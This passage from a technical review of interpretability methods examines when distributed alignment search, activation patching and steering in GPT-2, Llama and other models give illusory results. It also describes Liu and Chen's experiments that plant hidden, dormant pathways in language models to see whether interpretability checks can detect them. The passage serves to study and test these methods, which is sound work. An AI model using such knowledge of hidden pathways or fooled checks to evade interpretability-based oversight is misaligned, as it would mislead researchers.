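| Direction learned by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its nullspace part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole hidden activation | −8% | 0.0% |

Swapping along the learned direction removed almost half of the model's preference for the correct name. Removing the direction's nullspace part left less than a third of this effect, although W_out maps that part to zero. Swapping the whole activation slightly strengthened that preference. The layer as a whole therefore does not transmit the order, but swapping along one direction inside it can change the output as if it did.

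The direction is also close to the equal mixture of nullspace and row-space parts that gives the strongest effect in theory, with lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75 respectively. Activations for the two name orders are much further apart along the nullspace part. If the output responds linearly, the FLDD figures imply that base and source differ about six times as much along the nullspace part as along the row-space part. The row-space part is therefore only approximately dormant, which explains why swapping it alone still has some effect.

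Makelov and colleagues also measured what the layer writes into the residual stream along a direction that the name movers read. On ordinary inputs, this contribution depended only weakly on the order of the names, but after the swap it depended on the order strongly and in the opposite direction.

### Whether an IIA of 4.2 per cent is a finding

Wu and colleagues consider this result a failure to find any relevant structure. GPT-2 small answers about 92 per cent of the sentences correctly, and in their work on Alpaca they had seen IIAs of around 85 per cent even on data unlike the training pairs. In their view, DAS was not misleading here, because a researcher who used IIA would have seen 4.2 per cent and correctly concluded that the order was not in this MLP layer.

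They also object that FLDD can make a trivial change look large. Suppose the two names share all the probability, and a swap lowers the correct name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. *D* then falls from 0.02 to 0.01, so the FLDD is 50 per cent although the model's behaviour has hardly changed. FLDD is a ratio, so it does not measure the absolute size of a change.

On this task, however, the change is not trivial. An FLDD of 46.7 per cent reduces the average *D* from 3.3 to about 1.8. The odds in favour of the correct name fall from about 27 to 1 to about 6 to 1, which means that its probability falls from 96 to 85 per cent if we count only the two names. Reporting *D* before and after the swap would answer this objection better than reporting the ratio alone.

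Wu and colleagues' own experiments show that the low IIA is also weaker evidence than it seems. When they trained a direction on each attention head in layer 8 separately, every head had an IIA of 0 per cent, including heads 6 and 10, which Wang and colleagues had identified as sources of the order signal. When they combined all the heads except one, the IIA fell most if the missing head was 6 or 10. These two heads together still reached less than 20 per cent, and Wu and colleagues concluded that the information is spread across all the heads.

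A component with an IIA near zero may do nothing, or it may share a task with other components. Heads 6 and 10, for example, play a part despite their low IIAs. The FLDD of −8 per cent for the whole activation is better evidence that the MLP layer does not help to transmit the order.

Wu and colleagues also object to comparing how far apart the two name orders are along each part of the direction. They point out that an activation can correlate strongly with a concept and still have little effect on the output, so a difference in correlation cannot support a causal claim. This is correct, but the causal claim here also rests on swaps. The nullspace part cannot affect the output by itself, whatever it correlates with, and removing it greatly reduced the effect of the swap.

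The same distinction applies to Wu and colleagues' statement that the MLP activations carry hardly any information about the order. The activations contain this information, since the two orders are far apart along the nullspace part, but the layer passes little of it on.

### A hundred dimensions and random weights

The layer may hold the order in a larger subspace, so that a single direction captures too little of it. To test this, Makelov and colleagues trained DAS with 100 dimensions, in both the MLP layer and the residual stream. They then split each of the 100 learned directions into a part that affects later computation and a part that does not, and swapped the 200-dimensional subspace that all these parts span.

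| Place | 100 dimensions: FLDD | 100 dimensions: IIA | After splitting: FLDD | After splitting: IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-8 MLP | 62% | 13% | 17% | 2% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 190% | 89% | 200% | 86% |

The split subspace contains the original one, so the second swap copies more from the source, but in the MLP layer it had much less effect. This fits an illusory effect, which disappears when a subspace contains the disconnected and dormant parts separately. In the residual stream, splitting made almost no difference. The MLP layer's IIA of 13 per cent is still low, but it is harder to dismiss as a failed search than 4.2 per cent.

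Makelov and colleagues also tested whether the effect depends on what the layer has learned. Alongside the real MLP layer, they ran one with random weights, scaled so that its output was about as large. They trained DAS on the random layer's hidden activation and added to the real layer's output only the change that each swap caused in the random layer's output. The resulting direction lowered the model's preference for the correct name even more than the direction found in the real layer.

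A random layer in this position still receives the order of the names from the residual stream, and its output matrix can still write in the directions that the name movers read. This is apparently enough for DAS to succeed, so its success in the real layer is no evidence that training put the variable there. The real layer may also do something useful with the order, but the whole-activation swap shows no sign of this.

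### The same variable in the residual stream

DAS was much more successful in the residual stream after layer 8. Makelov and colleagues could not split this direction in the same way, because the later components together read every direction of the residual stream, so they used the three main name movers as a stand-in for those components. The matrices that determine where these three heads attend together read 192 of the 768 dimensions.

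| Part swapped | FLDD | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Direction learned by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its part that the name movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its part that the name movers ignore | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Gradient direction | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| Whole residual vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |

This time the learned direction, its relevant part and the whole activation all had large effects. The part that the name movers read makes up 91 per cent of the direction's length, compared with about half for a random direction.

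Makelov and colleagues computed the gradient direction in the table without using swaps. They calculated which small change to the residual vector would most shift the name movers' attention from one name to the other, and averaged the result over many sentences. The learned direction has a cosine of 0.78 with this gradient direction, while two random directions would have a cosine of about 0.03. In preliminary work on the same residual stream, the difference between the average activations for the two name orders had a cosine of about 0.85 with a direction from DAS, but swapping along it had a smaller effect than swapping along the DAS direction.

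On ordinary sentences, only the four heads that Wang and colleagues had identified, and not the layer-8 MLP, wrote different amounts along the learned direction for the two name orders. The direction therefore fits the known circuit, since the expected heads write to it and it resembles the direction that the name movers read.

Wu and colleagues located the order in the same place. The residual stream at the last token had an IIA of about 11 per cent before layer 8 and about 70 per cent after it. The output of layer 8's attention heads had an IIA of 48 per cent, while the inputs and outputs of the MLP layers had an IIA of 0 per cent throughout the model. Combining the 16 earlier token positions in the preceding layer gave an IIA of only 3 per cent. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* later used the same task on Pythia models.

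The residual stream is less prone to the illusion because it is a bottleneck. The order signal can bypass the layer-8 MLP, but the residual vector is the sum of everything that earlier components have written at that position, and later layers have no other copy. Makelov and colleagues go further in their 2024 conference version, claiming that a dormant direction in such a bottleneck cannot affect the output. The three-neuron network is a counterexample, so even in the residual stream DAS might choose a direction that only partly coincides with the signal.

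The results in the residual stream do not fully rule this out. Swapping the learned direction had a larger effect than copying the entire vector, 140.7 compared with 123.6 per cent. This may be because other differences between the two sentences favour the correct name, and only the full swap includes them. The direction may also convert some variation that does not affect the name movers into a change that does, which would be a weak form of the effect in the MLP layer. Removing the part that does not affect them lowered the FLDD to 127.5 per cent, as we would expect from the second explanation, but this does not rule out the first.

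### Factual recall

Makelov and colleagues found a stronger effect in GPT-2 XL (2019), a model with 1.5 billion parameters, when they tried to change which fact it recalled. For example, with "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the base and "The Colosseum is in" as the source, the swap should change the answer from "Paris" to "Rome". They used 40 pairs of facts from eight kinds of relation, such as the location of a landmark. For each pair and each MLP layer they tested, they trained one direction at the last token of the subject's name.

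When Makelov and colleagues swapped activations along the learned directions, the answer often changed. The effect disappeared when they swapped only the row-space part, and swapping the layer's whole hidden activation had a negligible effect. In the conference version, they report that the difference between the two subjects' activations had a cosine of about 0.9 with the nullspace part of the direction, but only about 0.4 with the row-space part. The swap therefore mostly used variation in dimensions that W_out ignores.

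Wu and colleagues' objection to the training and evaluation is strongest here. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. The counterfactual label was always the source's own answer, so the hypothesised algorithm simply returns that answer. With thousands of numbers to adjust and only one pair to fit, training could probably find many directions that produce the label, and few of them would work on another pair. Wu and colleagues would require many training examples and a separate test set.

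Because of this objection, the directions can't be taken to show how GPT-2 XL generally stores locations, but the objection does not explain why the whole-activation swap fails. If the MLP layer normally transmitted the answer at that token, copying its entire activation should transmit it too. The experiment therefore shows that an optimiser can find a direction that controls the answer in a layer that does not normally transmit it, at least when the direction is fitted to only one pair.

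According to the conference version, the problem appears worst when DAS overfits a small dataset. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues trained DAS on sentences with only two names and one template, and the directions worked much better on these sentences than on new ones. But in layers far from the known circuit, the directions had little effect even on the training sentences, so overfitting alone did not let DAS succeed in every layer. Memorised names also cannot explain the name-order result in the layer-8 MLP, because the test sentences contained new names.

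### Rank-1 edits

The factual-recall result may also explain a puzzle about editing models. ROME, a method that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes a stored fact by altering the output matrix of one MLP layer:

W′_out = W_out + **ab**ᵀ

The added matrix has rank 1. For a hidden activation **h**, it adds (**b**·**h**)**a** to the layer's output, so the change depends only on the component of **h** along **b** and is always in the direction of **a**. In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that such edits succeed even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored.

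Makelov and colleagues prove that every swap along a direction **v** in an MLP layer has a matching edit. We choose

**a** = (**v**·(**h**_source − **h**_base)) W_out**v**

and any **b** for which **b**·**h**_base = 1. On the base input, the edited layer then gives the same output as the swap.

For example, let W_out = (0, 2), **h**_base = (1, 0) and **h**_source = (5, 0). The first neuron has no effect on the layer's output, and the second neuron is 0 on both inputs. A swap along (1, 1)/√2 changes the output from 0 to 4. The matching edit has **a** = 4 and, for instance, **b** = (1, 0), which changes the output weights to (4, 2). The edited layer also gives 4 on the base input, because the first neuron now has a nonzero weight. The edit requires only an activation that identifies the subject, so the layer need not have stored the new answer beforehand.

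An edit is permanent and applies at every token, whereas a swap changes one token in one run. In the tests on GPT-2 XL, this difference had little effect on whether the model gave the new answer.

Makelov and colleagues also did the reverse and approximated ROME edits by changes along a single direction. They replaced each activation **h** with **h** − (**v**·**h**)**v**, where **v** could have any length. In layers 20 to 35, these edits closely matched the ROME edits on all the paper's measures. After they removed the nullspace part of **v**, the probability of the new answer rose by less than 0.001 of the largest possible rise in every case. The approximated edits therefore depended almost entirely on variation that the unedited layer ignores.

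This would explain why editing works in so many layers. Many layers have activations that identify the subject and an output matrix that can write the new answer, whether or not those layers normally help to recall the fact. An edit can acceptably use a dormant pathway, since its purpose is to change the model, but its success does not show that the layer stored the original fact. The evidence comes from only one model, and the tests did not check whether related facts changed consistently.

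### Hidden structure or an illusion

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion", but they agree that MLP layers between two communicating components will often contain such directions. They say well-supported examples would be interesting evidence of hidden causal structure, which a good method should be able to find.

The random-weight experiment makes it harder to see such a direction as part of how the model solves the task. A random layer contains no learned structure, but DAS found an even more effective direction there. In that case, the search revealed that the order signal passes by the layer and that the layer can write to the name movers. These facts describe where the layer is and what it could do, whereas the hypothesised algorithm describes what the model does on ordinary sentences.

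Makelov and colleagues had already addressed these objections in their 2023 paper, before the reply appeared. They cite the random-weight experiment and argue that it is implausible for every MLP layer along the way to contain cancelling signals, though they accept that they cannot rule this out for any particular layer. Geiger co-wrote both the conference version and the reply, which suggests that the two positions are closer than their titles imply. The conference version also presents the residual-stream direction as a success for DAS.

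The disagreement matters little to someone who only wants to control the model, because they can use the MLP direction regardless of what the layer normally does. But for understanding how the model chooses a name, the −8 per cent from swapping the whole layer matters more than the 46.7 per cent from swapping one direction in it.

### Checks on a learned subspace

Besides searching in bottlenecks, Makelov and colleagues recommend checking more than the effect on the output. Their experiments and the reply suggest several tests:

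| Check | Warning sign | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Test on new names and templates | The effect shrinks | An unused pathway can also work on new sentences |
| Swap the whole component | The effect disappears or reverses | The component may transmit the variable along another direction |
| Swap only the part that later layers read | The effect mostly disappears | The remaining part may itself be dormant on ordinary inputs |
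| Repeat the search with random weights in the component | The search works as well as before | The learned weights may matter without transmitting the variable |
| Find what writes to the direction and what reads it | The component writes little to it on ordinary inputs | The same components may also use other directions |

The warning signs are not conclusive either. Swapping a whole component can fail because two signals inside it cancel, or because other changes in the activation offset the effect. In the three-neuron network, swapping only the part that later layers read could not distinguish the correct neuron from the mixed direction, so that test is most useful when a connection bypasses the component, as in the layer-8 MLP.

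The first three checks need only additional runs of the model. The random-weight check requires new training, and a researcher should compare FLDD as well as IIA, since a single component may shift the scores without changing any answers. For the name task, the last check gave the strongest support for the residual-stream direction, because it compared the direction with the heads that write the signal and the heads that read it. That check was possible only because Wang and colleagues had already identified those heads. For a task without a known circuit, a researcher would first have to find the components that communicate the variable, which DAS was supposed to help with.

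## Patched activations that no input produces

In the layer-8 MLP of GPT-2, a swap could move the activation along a direction that hardly varies on ordinary inputs. A swap can also produce an unusual activation even when every coordinate varies widely, because the source's value in one coordinate may never occur together with the base's values in the others.

Suppose the activations for some variable lie on a circle of radius 1, roughly as they do for the days of the week, and we swap the first coordinate.

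| Base | Source | After the swap | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1.41 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.8) | 1.13 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1 |

Every number in the third column comes from a natural activation, meaning one that some input produces, but only the last result lies on the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call this departure from the natural activations divergence. They prove that if swapping coordinates between activations in a set always gives another activation in the set, then the set contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. The proof builds any such combination by swapping in one coordinate at a time, with each result staying in the set. A convex set (one without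 holes or dents) that meets this condition must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. For DAS, the corresponding condition is that every value the activation can take within the learned subspace occurs with every value the rest of the activation can take.

This contradicts Wu and colleagues' remark, in their reply to Makelov and colleagues, that interchange interventions stay among the activations that inputs can produce "by construction". Christopher Potts co-authored both papers. In the three-neuron network, swapping *h*₃ gave (1, 0, 5), which no input produces because natural activations have the form (*x*, 0, *x*). Swapping along the mixed direction gave (3, 2, 1), which is closer to the natural activations, at a distance of 2.4 compared with 2.8, so choosing between the swaps by distance alone would select the wrong one.

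### Measuring divergence

Grant and colleagues used the earth mover's distance (EMD) to measure how far altered activations diverged from natural ones. The EMD is the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to turn it into another set. For example, the shortest way to turn {0, 2} into {1, 4} is to move 0 to 1 and 2 to 4, which gives an EMD of 1.5. Their baseline was the EMD between two sets of natural activations.

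All three interventions tested had a higher EMD than the baseline. The first added mean differences to activations in Llama 3 8B Instruct (2024) to change which attribute the model connects with which entity in a text. The second replaced activations in the same model with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. The third made swaps with Boundless DAS in Alpaca (2023) on the price task.

These results don't support a ranking of the methods, because the tasks and layers differ, and a reconstruction is meant to reproduce an activation while the other two methods are meant to change it. EMD also counts every dimension, whether or not later layers use it. Grant and colleagues stress that the divergence does not by itself invalidate any of the methods.

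### Harmless divergence

Divergence within a matrix's nullspace does not change the result of multiplying by that matrix. Grant and colleagues extend this idea to the whole remaining network *f*. The behavioural nullspace contains every change **v** for which *f*(**h** + **v**) = *f*(**h**) for all activations **h** in a chosen set. Such a change does not affect claims about what *f* computes, but it may alter the layers in between and so undermine claims about how *f* computes it.

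They also describe a case in which two variables usually rise together, so that natural activations include (1, 1) and (3, 3), and later layers read only the sign of the second variable. Replacing the second coordinate of (3, 3) with that of (1, 1) gives (3, 1), a combination that never occurs, but the output stays the same.

Grant and colleagues place this case in the behavioural nullspace, although it does not meet their definition. The swap added (0, −2). Adding the same vector to (1, 1) would make the second coordinate negative and could change the output, so whether a change is harmless can depend on the starting activation.

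### A mean difference that activates a silent unit

Divergence is pernicious when it undermines the claim that an experiment is meant to support. In Grant and colleagues' main example, adding a mean difference gives the desired answer through a unit that no natural activation switches on. The network receives an activation of four numbers and computes three units, where ReLU replaces negative values with 0:

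unit 1 = ReLU(0.75*h*₁ + 0.25*h*₂ + 0.5*h*₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(*h*₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(*h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄)

The score is the sum of the units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations, and the difference between the class means is **d** = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ = (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
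| A₂ = (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B₁ = (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₂ = (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₁ + **d** = (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B₂ + **d** = (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Mean of class A = (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding **d** changes both B activations to class A. For B₁, the change comes entirely from unit 3, which outputs 0 on all four natural activations. Before the ReLU, unit 3 has the value 0 for both A activations, −1 for B₁ and −2 for B₂. Adding **d** raises this value by the average gap of 1.5, which takes B₁ past the class A value of 0 to 0.5.

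A swap along **d** avoids this because its size depends on the two inputs. With either A activation as the source, the swap adds only two thirds of **d** to B₁. Unit 3 then reaches exactly 0 and stays inactive, but the answer remains B. For B₂, the swap adds four thirds of **d** and changes the answer through units 1 and 2, the units normally used for class A.

To confirm that divergence caused the change, Grant and colleagues move the altered activation to the nearest mixture of class A activations, and the network then stops answering A. But the nearest mixture for both B₁ + **d** and B₂ + **d** is the mean of class A, which has a score of 0. The network therefore also stops answering A for B₂ + **d**, where the original success involved only a unit that class A uses.

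### Cancelling signals and delayed effects

Swaps can cause similar problems. In an appendix, Grant and colleagues give another example of cancelling signals, with the output *y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂ + ½*h*₃ + ½*h*₄, where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are equal on every input. The output is 1 for the base (1, 1, 1, 1) and −1 for the source (3, 3, −1, −1). Replacing only *h*₂ in the base with its source value also gives −1, although *h*₃ and *h*₄, which normally determine the output, have not changed. Like Makelov and colleagues, they consider exact cancellation unlikely in practice, but it could arise when the inputs vary in only a few dimensions.

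A swap or steering vector may also have an effect that appears only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the three-unit network with a class C, whose score is unit 3 plus a context value minus 1. For B₁ + **d**, the other two classes both score 0.25 and ties go to A, so the network answers A until the context value exceeds 0.75, and C above that. On natural activations unit 3 is 0, and C wins only above 1.25. An experiment that used only context values below 0.75 would not reveal this difference, and one cannot test every context.

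Whether a change is harmful depends on the claim, so a fixed rule can't classify changes by itself. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score responses, flags activations that are far from the average relative to their normal spread, and labels them pernicious if their effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in output. This rule would reject many good swaps that create a new combination, because successful swaps usually have large effects. It would also accept changes like the one to class C if the researcher tested only contexts where they have little effect.

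### The counterfactual latent loss

Grant and colleagues propose training DAS to keep patched activations close to natural ones. For each swap, they collect natural activations in which every variable of the hypothesised algorithm has the value intended after the swap. The average of these is the counterfactual latent vector, **h**_CL. For a patched activation **h′**, the additional loss is

*L*_CL = ½‖**h′** − **h**_CL‖² − ½ cos(**h′**, **h**_CL)

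and the total loss is ε*L*_CL + *L*_DAS, where ε sets the weight of the new term. Suppose that **h**_CL = (−1, 1) and a swap gives (−1.4, −0.2), as in the earlier example of two correlated variables. The squared-distance term is 0.8 and the cosine is 0.6, so the loss is 0.5. A swap that gives exactly (−1, 1) has a loss of −0.5.

When Grant and colleagues added this loss to Boundless DAS on Alpaca, small values of ε reduced the EMD without lowering IIA. Few of the existing inputs had the required combination of values, so the researchers generated a suitable input for every swap.

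They also tried a version that replaces the DAS loss entirely and compares activations only within each variable's subspace. It uses activations and the values of the variables but not the network's output, so in this respect it is more like averaging than DAS. They tested it on artificial activations with two meaningful coordinates and 16 noise coordinates, which a small network sorted into ten classes. On classes left out of the search, the EMD along the two meaningful coordinates was 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS. The IIAs were almost the same, at 0.999 and 0.997.

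The benefit was clearer when they learned the subspaces on closely spaced classes and tested them on widely spaced ones, or the reverse. Training on the new loss alone then gave a higher IIA than ordinary DAS. Over 30 training runs, the EMD during training explained 73 per cent of the variance in IIA on the other group of classes, and IIA fell by about 3 percentage points for each increase of 0.1 in EMD. But the runs mixed three types of training, which may have affected EMD and IIA independently.

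Each artificial class formed a single cluster, so its mean was a typical member. When a class does not form a single cluster, its mean can be misclassified, as happens with class A in the three-unit network. There, the new loss would pull activations towards the misclassified mean. Combining it with the DAS loss would counteract this, because the DAS loss penalises the wrong answer.

### Combinations that cannot occur

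One could object that an intervention is supposed to create new situations, so it has to leave the natural range. Some swaps in the price task do require this. One algorithm for the task checks whether a price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound. If the base price is above both bounds and the source price is below both, swapping in the source's result for the first check implies a price below the lower bound and above the upper one. No input can produce this combination, so there is no natural activation to average for **h**_CL.

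Such a swap can still be informative. If the network gives the counterfactual label, later layers can combine the two checks even in an impossible case. But the result depends on how those layers respond to an unfamiliar activation, and they may work differently on ordinary inputs. Grant and colleagues add that a researcher might deliberately move an activation along a supposedly unused direction to confirm that nothing happens.

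The objection applies to only some divergence between patched and natural activations. If we reverse the base and source, the swap corresponds to a price between the two bounds, which many inputs have. We can then compare the patched activation with natural ones, and a large difference needs another explanation.

### Activations that look natural but work the wrong way

Keeping patched activations close to natural ones is less reassuring than it would otherwise be, because the misleading swaps are not necessarily the distant ones. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested this by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small (2019), two Pythia models (2023) and Qwen2.5-7B (2024). The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. After each intervention, Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to see whether a successful result depended on them.

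They then measured how often a success that depended on a planted pathway was further from the natural activations than a genuine success was. Chance is 0.5. When the task was to choose a pronoun's gender, two common measures of distance gave rates between 0.21 and 0.46, so the misleading successes were usually closer to natural activations, like the mixed direction in the three-neuron network. On subject–verb agreement, the rates never exceeded 0.62. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small change in the activations alter the decision, while genuine successes often need a larger one.

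Looking at later layers worked better. On GPT-2's gender task, at least 98.5 per cent of DAS's successes came mainly from planted pathways that drove individual neurons outside their normal range. When Liu and Chen penalised unusual activity in the later layers during training, this share fell below 5 per cent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 to 87–89 per cent. They tested the penalty only on GPT-2. The penalty helped little when they barred DAS from the directions that carry the variable, because at least 92 per cent of the remaining successes still came mainly from the planted pathways.

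The planted pathways that were hardest to detect kept every later neuron within its normal range and made only the combination unusual. A test that restricts each neuron to its normal range caught no more than 2.6 per cent of them. In models without planted pathways, the same test found that at most 0.8 per cent of successful standard interventions relied heavily on neurons outside their range. Because the test misses most unusual combinations, this low rate does not rule them out. When Liu and Chen barred DAS from the main directions in Qwen2.5-7B, the share relying heavily on out-of-range neurons was about 30 per cent for subject–verb agreement.

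### Large multiples of a mean difference

Steering can push a coordinate to a value that no input produces, as it did in the two-neuron network. A swap along a single direction instead inserts a value that occurs naturally, though perhaps not together with the rest of the activation. Steering by larger multiples pushes the coordinate further outside its natural range, and Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiply features by up to 15.

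In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that adding a mean difference almost surely gives an activation that no prompt produces exactly. There are only countably many prompts, so they produce only countably many activations in a continuous space, and the probability of landing on one is zero. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic and certain smooth activation functions. It holds even for tiny steps, so it can't be used to determine when steering becomes a problem.

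The distance between steered activations and those that real prompts produce is more informative. On three small models from 2024 and 2025, Mishra and colleagues searched token by token for prompts of the same length that would reproduce the steered activations. They found no match, and the closest prompt was usually the original one, even when the steering step was large. Steering had moved the activations away from those of the original prompt without bringing them close to those of another.

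Even a small step can leave the natural range if the activations lie on a curve. Suppose they lie on the unit circle, with one day at (1, 0) and another at (0, 1), so the difference between them is **d** = (−1, 1). Adding **d** to the first day gives the second, but adding half of it gives (0.5, 0.5), which is inside the circle, and adding twice as much gives (−1, 2), which is outside. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) found this effect in Llama 3.1 8B (2024), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They moved activations from one weekday's average to another's, in a straight line or along a curve fitted through all the averages. Along the curve, the predicted day changed gradually through the days in between, whereas along the straight line it jumped between non-adjacent days. The straight line also produced less natural outputs,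 scoring 0.93 compared with 0.34 for the curve, on a scale where 0 matches the model's ordinary outputs.

*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) also links methods that assume linearity to unnatural activations and less fluent text. It trains a second model on natural activations and uses it to correct steered ones. This correction cannot guarantee that the steered model uses the right mechanism, because Liu and Chen found that misleading activations are often close to natural ones.

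Pushing activations outside their natural range does not always activate a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen's tests on unmodified models included mean differences multiplied by up to 5, and at most 0.2 per cent of the successes relied heavily on later neurons outside their normal range. In models with planted pathways, they took directions that DAS had learned before the planting and multiplied the swaps by up to 4. On the gender task, planted pathways that drove neurons outside their range then accounted for 31 to 77 per cent of the successes. Liu and Chen had designed many of these pathways to respond just beyond the natural range, so the figures measure what overshooting can do when such pathways exist, not how common they are.

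## How much freedom the learned map may have

DAS picks a subspace because swapping it produces a high IIA, so the high IIA is not independent evidence for the subspace. A flexible enough search might reach the same score on a network that does not represent the causal variable. When Geiger and colleagues introduced DAS in 2023, they checked for this by running it on networks with random weights. IIA stayed at chance when these networks were small, but it rose when the hidden layer was much larger than the input.

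A wide layer helps DAS search for a subspace in two ways. First, even with random weights, the layer computes many different mixtures of its input, so some directions vary with the causal variable while others affect the output. DAS can combine these directions, as it did in Makelov and colleagues' random MLP layer. Second, the search has more parameters to adjust. A subspace of *k* dimensions in an activation with *n* entries has *k*(*n* − *k*) independent parameters. That is 64 for 8 dimensions among 16 neurons, and about 4.2 million for the 2,137-dimensional subspace that Boundless DAS found in a 4,096-dimensional residual stream.

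These counts apply to rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any alignment map φ, which is an invertible function that re-expresses an activation so that separate coordinates hold separate variables. Swaps work as in DAS, with φ replacing the rotation *R* and φ⁻¹ replacing its inverse.

### Five conditions for a perfect match

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that, with no limit on φ, any algorithm for a task matches any network perfectly if five conditions hold:

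1. One could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Two different inputs never give the same activations in any layer, so every layer keeps all the information about the input.
3. For every layer and every possible output, there is some activation from which the later layers rank that output above all others. No input has to produce this activation.
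4. The network is large enough to give each variable a neuron of its own, in the order in which the algorithm computes the variables, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network already gives the correct output for every input.

None of these conditions concerns how the network computes its outputs. The second holds with probability 1 for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding. In its small trained networks, the study found no two inputs with the same activations. The third can fail in language models, because the final matrix may be unable to rank certain tokens first, but this seems rare in practice.

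### A map that contains the answers

The proof works by storing the correct answers in the map. We can see this in the two-neuron network for "*p* and *q*", which has the score h₁ + h₂ − 1.8. An unusual algorithm for the same task first computes a variable *W*, which is true if exactly one of *p* and *q* is true, and then returns "true" if *q* is true and *W* is false. This algorithm gives the correct answer on all four inputs, but the network never computes *W*, because it only rotates its inputs and adds them up.

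We number the four natural activations 1 to 4, for the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) in that order. The map φ sends activation number *m* to the point (*m*, *m*). Each coordinate alone identifies the input, so we can read *W* from the first and *q* from the second. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives a point whose first coordinate is the source's number and whose second is the base's. If the two inputs differ, no input produces this point, so we can choose which activation φ⁻¹ returns for it. We choose an unused activation from which the network gives the counterfactual label.

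| Base | Source | Point after the swap | Counterfactual label | Activation we assign | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 2) | true | (1, 1) | 0.2 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (4, 2) | true | (1, 1.1) | 0.3 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 4) | true | (1, 1.2) | 0.4 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (3, 4) | false | (0.5, 0.5) | −0.8 |

The other eight pairs of different inputs all have the label "false", so we assign them unused activations with negative scores. The map then gives the right label on all sixteen pairs, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is perfect even though the network does not compute the variable.

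No rotation can do this. With (0, 1) as the base and (0, 0) as the source, the score must rise by more than 1.20, but swapping along a single direction raises it by at most 0.41. The best direction gives the right label on 14 of the 16 pairs, an IIA of 88 per cent. However, leaving every activation unchanged already gives the right label on 12 pairs, or 75 per cent, because most of the labels are "false".

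The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. There may be infinitely many natural activations, but we can list them. The activations that lead to a given output fill at least a small region, which contains more points than any list, so some always remain unused. The spare neuron in each layer carries the values of earlier variables forward. The fifth condition covers the case where base and source are the same input, when the swap changes nothing and so the network's own answer has to be correct.

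### What the theorem does not guarantee

A map of this kind lists answers for particular inputs and has no rule for any others. The paper describes its construction as extreme overfitting. The construction does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, or that a learned map would work on new inputs. It also does not apply to rotations, as the example shows. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether flexible maps mislead researchers in practice.

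*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* compares three kinds of map. The first leaves the activation as it is and swaps individual neurons, which a search adds one at a time. The second is the orthogonal map of ordinary DAS. The third is a reversible neural network, which can bend the activation space but still has an exact inverse. Each of its layers splits the vector into two halves, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and computes

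*y*₁ = *x*₁ + *F*(*x*₂)

*y*₂ = *x*₂ + *G*(*y*₁)

where *F* and *G* are small networks. To undo the layer, we compute *x*₂ = *y*₂ − *G*(*y*₁) and then *x*₁ = *y*₁ − *F*(*x*₂). For example, if *F* squares its input and *G* doubles it, (3, 2) becomes (7, 16). Subtracting 14 from 16 gives back the 2, and subtracting 4 from 7 gives back the 3. This works for any *F* and *G*, so a researcher can make the map more flexible by widening them or by adding layers.

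### Reversible maps on the equality task

The study first repeated the hierarchical equality experiment on trained networks with 16 neurons per layer. With orthogonal maps, IIA again fell sharply by the third layer, for both the algorithm with two relations and the one with only the left relation. With a ten-layer reversible map, IIA was close to perfect in all three network layers.

The earlier finding that the relations are present in layer 1 and gone by layer 3 therefore depends on using a linear map. The two results are compatible if layer 3 still contains enough information to work out both relations but no longer keeps them in separate directions. The reversible map can then separate them.

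For the algorithm that stores the identity of the first object, IIA stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of map. Further tests suggested that the activations still encoded the object's identity, so the reversible network was probably too small to learn a map that extracts it.

In the first layer of untrained networks, the most flexible map reached an IIA of more than 80 per cent in the best of five runs, compared with about 50 per cent by chance. Simpler maps gradually caught up as training went on. The theorem does not predict the result on untrained networks, because they do not solve the task and so do not meet its fifth condition.

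### Perfect scores on untrained language models

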